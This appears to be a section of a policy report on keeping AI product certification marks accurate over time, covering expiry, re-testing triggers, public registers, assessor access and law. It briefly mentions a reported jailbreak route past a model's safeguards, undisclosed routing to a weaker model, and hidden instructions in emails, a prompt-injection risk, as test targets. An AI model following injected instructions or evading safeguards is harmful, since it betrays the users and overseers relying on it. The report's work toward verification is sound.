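If 30% of bad chatbots get the mark, it helps even when teachers become much less careful. If 90% do, bad chatbots get it as often as good ones, and pupils are worse off if teachers become any less careful. In the bacteria experiment described earlier, people who believed a system was certified were about 5% less vigilant. A similar drop would lower the teachers' catch rate from 50% to about 47.5%, so a mark given to 60% of bad chatbots would still help. A mark like TRUSTe's, which bad sites got more often than good ones, would do harm even if users stayed as careful as before.

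The scheme owner needs to know how often bad products pass, and can estimate this from repeat tests and tests of products that never applied. The scheme should require applicants to hand over every relevant result, including failures, and the mark should cover only the configuration that passed. A product that later fails must lose the mark, or the seller has little reason to fix it. Repeat tests will cost money, and sellers may offer to pay for them if they can keep choosing their own assessors. The scheme owner should refuse, because assessors would still have a reason to be lenient.

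## Keeping a mark true after it is issued

Even an independent assessor with no reason to be lenient can test the product only as it is during the week of the test. The homework chatbot could earn its mark in September and behave quite differently by November while still displaying the mark.

Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic limited how well a newly launched model would help with AI research without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic made the model refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and notify the user. A test run in launch week would have recorded behaviour that soon disappeared. A seller can also change what a product does without changing the model, by adding a tool or a permission.

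A safety test result can become outdated as attacks improve, even if the model doesn't change. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June that governments and outside testers had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. Within days, the US government froze both models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a possible way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called it narrow, so the original finding may still be true, but a buyer who took that finding to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards had reason to reconsider.

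The users can change too. If a school buys the chatbot for fifteen-year-olds and later gives it to seven-year-olds, the test results no longer cover the pupils who use it.

### Which version, and until when

A scheme owner has to decide how precisely the mark identifies the product. Buyers recognise a name like "Larch Tutor 2", but a mark tied to that name would cover updates that nobody tested. A build number is exact, but it may change every week. The best compromise is to print the version on the badge and list the exact build in a public register.

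The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), which sets the rules for labels on connected devices, requires a hash value for every file that a manufacturer submits for software analysis. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The homework company can't hash a model it rents, but it can hash its own instructions, filter settings and list of tools.

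The label has to identify the model by the laboratory's version name, which may not be enough. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or the weaker Opus 4.8 was answering, because the system passed some prompts to Opus. On one benchmark, it did so every time. The identifier should therefore list every model that may answer and the rule for choosing between them.

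The mark also needs an expiry date. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and awards up to five stars, keeps its tests unchanged for three years at a time. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of its three-year period plus two more periods, or roughly six to nine years. In its advice to consumers, Euro NCAP simplifies this to six years and explains that ratings expire "not because the vehicle has changed, but because safety standards have evolved."

 

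After a rating expires, Euro NCAP treats newly built cars as unrated, but cars built while the rating was valid keep it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme* keeps a label valid for as long as the manufacturer provides security updates, up to three years.

A long validity period suits schools with multi-year contracts and spreads the cost of testing. A full Euro NCAP assessment, for example, takes at least six cars and costs several hundred thousand euros. Claims that depend on what attackers know are better suited to a short period. For AI, a reasonable starting point would be a year for a measured failure rate and six months for a "testers did not find" claim. Both would end early if the laboratory stopped supporting the model. These periods are a judgement, and the scheme owner should shorten them if re-tests often overturn results.

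Buyers also have to check the date. Fleet Auto News reports that the Toyota Prado had no valid rating from ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, as of January 2023, because nobody had tested a new model within six years. It advises fleet managers to specify the date stamp in their purchasing rules, since "five stars" alone could refer to an outdated test.

### What reopens the assessment

Euro NCAP publishes in advance which differences between versions of a car matter. If a version's weight is within 10% of the tested car's, the difference in weight doesn't require new data. If the difference is between 10% and 20%, the manufacturer can supply its own crash data, and beyond that Euro NCAP requires official tests. Manufacturers should report a facelift about four months before release. If they don't, Euro NCAP may assume that the car no longer meets its rating. An AI scheme needs the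 same default for unreported changes, because the seller may be the only party that knows about them.

AI has no measure as convenient as weight, and one new line of instructions can matter more than a new model. A long list of triggers catches more of these changes, but it also swamps assessors and discourages sellers from fixing faults. Brinsa proposes targeted checks for narrow changes and an independent assessment for a major jump in autonomy, under criteria published in advance. Otherwise, he warns, the seller and the certifier will settle each case in private. A scheme could start with these rules:

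| Event | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|
| New colours or layout | A note in the register |
| New instructions or filter settings | The seller's test results, with spot checks by the assessor |
| Urgent safety fix | Release at once, then a test within two weeks |
| New model, tool, permission or language | A test by the assessor before the mark covers it |
| New group of users, such as younger pupils | A test with simulated users from that group |
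| New attack that works on similar products | A repeat of the affected tests, even if the product is unchanged |

Periodic re-testing catches changes that the seller didn't report or notice. Euro NCAP reviews each rating every 12 months, but the manufacturer only has to confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged or still meet the criteria. Energy Star's certifiers, by contrast, must retest a share of certified models each year, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a list of the products it disqualifies.

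The assessor should repeat the original test to see whether the product has changed, and also test it with current methods to see whether the claim still holds. Renewal should depend on the results from current methods. The register should explain that a worse result with better methods doesn't mean the chatbot has deteriorated.

### Incidents, suspension and the register

The scheme owner must decide which incidents sellers have to report, how quickly, and who sees the reports. Sellers may be more candid if the reports are private, but schools need to know about faults that could affect their pupils. One solution is to publish a short factual notice within days and the analysis later. After its July incident, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported what had happened and its immediate response, then investigated why the models had behaved that way (AISI, 2026). Separating the two also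 leaves room to correct the explanation, as Anthropic had to do when it withdrew its first account of why its own incidents had happened.

A scheme owner can suspend a mark as soon as it receives a credible report, or investigate first. Immediate suspension protects users, but a rival could trigger it with a false report. Singapore's agency asks the manufacturer to fix the problem, or has the label reviewed or removed. Euro NCAP suspends a rating on its website if the manufacturer fails to provide the yearly confirmation. For AI, a missing confirmation or an unreported permission should lead to automatic suspension, because the scheme owner can verify either in minutes. If someone reports a jailbreak, the scheme owner should quickly try to reproduce it before suspending the mark, unless the possible harm is severe.

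The public register makes these decisions visible. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*, each label carries a registration number, and shoppers can check the agency's list of labelled products. If a register lists only current marks, though, a buyer can't tell a withdrawn product from one that never applied. The agency's *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme Archived Certified Product List* solves this for a separate scheme by keeping old certificates online with issue and expiry dates.

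A register also has to stay available after its owner stops running it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* reports that Finland decided to close its own label scheme, which ended the two countries' recognition of each other's labels on 1 August 2025. An AI scheme should arrange in advance for another organisation to host its records. Caven and colleagues found that few people open the pages behind a label, so the scheme should also serve online badges from the register. A suspended badge would then change wherever it appears.

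### Four models in seven weeks

Suppose a laboratory released four models at even intervals, the last seven weeks after the first, and one team spent 20 working days on each, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The team would finish the fourth model nine weeks after its release. With two teams, one would always be free to start on a new model the day it came out, but each result would still arrive four weeks after launch unless the developer gave them earlier access.

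A chatbot seller can keep using the tested version of a model until the laboratory retires it. When the seller updates to a new model, the scheme owner has three options.

| | Full re-test | Test of the change only | Certified update process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A claim about the new version | A claim about the new version, if the change has no side effects elsewhere | A claim that the developer tests its updates |
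| Assessor's time | About four weeks | A few days | A yearly audit |
| Main weakness | The seller may update again before the result arrives | It can miss unexpected effects | It relies on the developer's own tests |

Side effects are a serious problem for tests that cover only what the developer meant to change. In the study of warmer-sounding models described earlier, training that changed a model's tone also made it more likely to give unsafe medical advice. An assessor who tested only the tone would have missed this. Changes outside the model, such as a new filter, are usually easier to isolate.

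Certifying the update process is the only option that can keep pace with weekly releases, but the mark then has to describe the process rather than the chatbot's behaviour. Random full re-tests would make the mark stronger. Suppose a developer releases 26 updates a year, six of them bad, and the assessor fully tests five at random. The chance of testing at least one bad update is about 76%. If only one update is bad, the chance falls to 19%, so random tests are better at detecting a developer who releases many bad updates than at catching a single one.

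A sensible scheme would require a full re-test for a new model, a test of the change for a new filter, and a certified process for routine updates. The register should show which kind of evidence supports the current version.

### Assessors who lose access

Keeping a mark true requires continued access to the product and the model behind it. Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before the model launched on 1 September 2026.

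TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's report that the institute had never before missed a major model and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, so this could have been a single decision rather than a policy.

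Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 11 October, the Telegraph had reported that the US government had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

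The institute missed the launch but included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the replays it published on 23 October. A mark issued on launch day could not have used those findings. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights quoted by TNW, argues that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A scheme owner can't compel a laboratory to give access to its model, but it can make access a condition of the mark. The licence should require access to every update for as long as the mark is valid. If access stops, the scheme owner should record this in the register at once, and the mark should lapse after perhaps 30 days. This is hard on a seller whose supplier or government decided to end access, but otherwise buyers would be relying on a check that has ended.

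### What the law guarantees

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't give outside assessors a right of access. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. As passed in 2025, the law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But it defines these incidents as severe events, so harmful advice to one pupil would probably not qualify, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A scheme's register therefore needs its own incident reports. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

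Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). These powers don't guarantee that the office will test every model before release, and they don't give private assessors any access of their own.

Access also doesn't settle how to interpret a test. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests because it assumed the model could have done the task. That is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower capability for a similar model. Lena proposes that the office keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare them.

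The US federal system is voluntary and mostly secret, and a seller can't base a public claim on a test whose content and result buyers cannot see. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes an executive order under which participating developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The cyber benchmarks are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the government had not published the testing framework it finalised in August.

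### An email assistant gains permission to send

Suppose an assistant called Finch Mail 3.1 earns its mark on 14 September 2026. It drafts replies and waits for the user to press "send". On 9 November, the company adds a setting that lets it send messages without asking. The model is the same, but each claim on the certificate needs to be checked again.

| Claim on the certificate | Status on 9 November | Reason |
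|---|---|---|
| "The company's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001" | Survives | The auditor examined the company's processes |
| "Version 3.1 made serious mistakes in 4 of 4,000 test drafts in September 2026" | Survives as a dated result | It describes drafts, not the number of mistakes that reach recipients |
| "It refused 1,940 of 2,000 requests for scam emails in September 2026" | Survives as a dated result | The new tool adds to the model's instructions, so the rate with sending on may differ |
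| "Testers could not get it to pass a client's data to a stranger in 20 days of trying" | Lapses with sending on | The tested version had no means of sending anything |
| "It cannot send email" | False, unless an administrator locks the setting off | Any other user can switch sending on |

The assessor doesn't have to repeat every test. The new tests should concentrate on emails from strangers that contain hidden instructions, messages sent to the wrong person, and whether the user can stop a message in time. The assessor should also check some fresh drafts with sending enabled, in case the new tool has affected the writing. If the rate of serious mistakes had risen from 0.1% to 1%, a sample of 400 drafts would contain at least one serious mistake about 98% of the time. If the rate had only doubled to 0.2%, the sample would contain none about 45% of the time, so finding none would not rule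 out a smaller increase.

Some customers will never switch sending on, and withdrawing the whole mark would tell them nothing useful. Euro NCAP handles a similar problem with a table that shows which versions of a car a rating covers. The register for Finch Mail could do the same:

| Field | Entry on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Status | Certified only with sending locked off. Not certified with sending available. |
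| Build | 3.1.7. The assessor confirmed today that the lock removes the sending tool. |
| What changed | The company added permission to send email without the user's approval |
| Claims withdrawn | "It cannot send email" and the finding on clients' data, except where sending is locked off |
| Next step | Tests with sending on begin on 16 November; result due on 11 December |
| Incidents | None reported |
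| Expiry | 14 March 2027, unchanged |
| History | Certified on 14 September 2026; earlier entries remain available |

The company should also remove the badge from the screen of any account that can send email, since most users won't look at the register. If it had released the setting without telling the scheme owner, the status of every version should have been "Suspended" until the assessor confirmed what the lock does.
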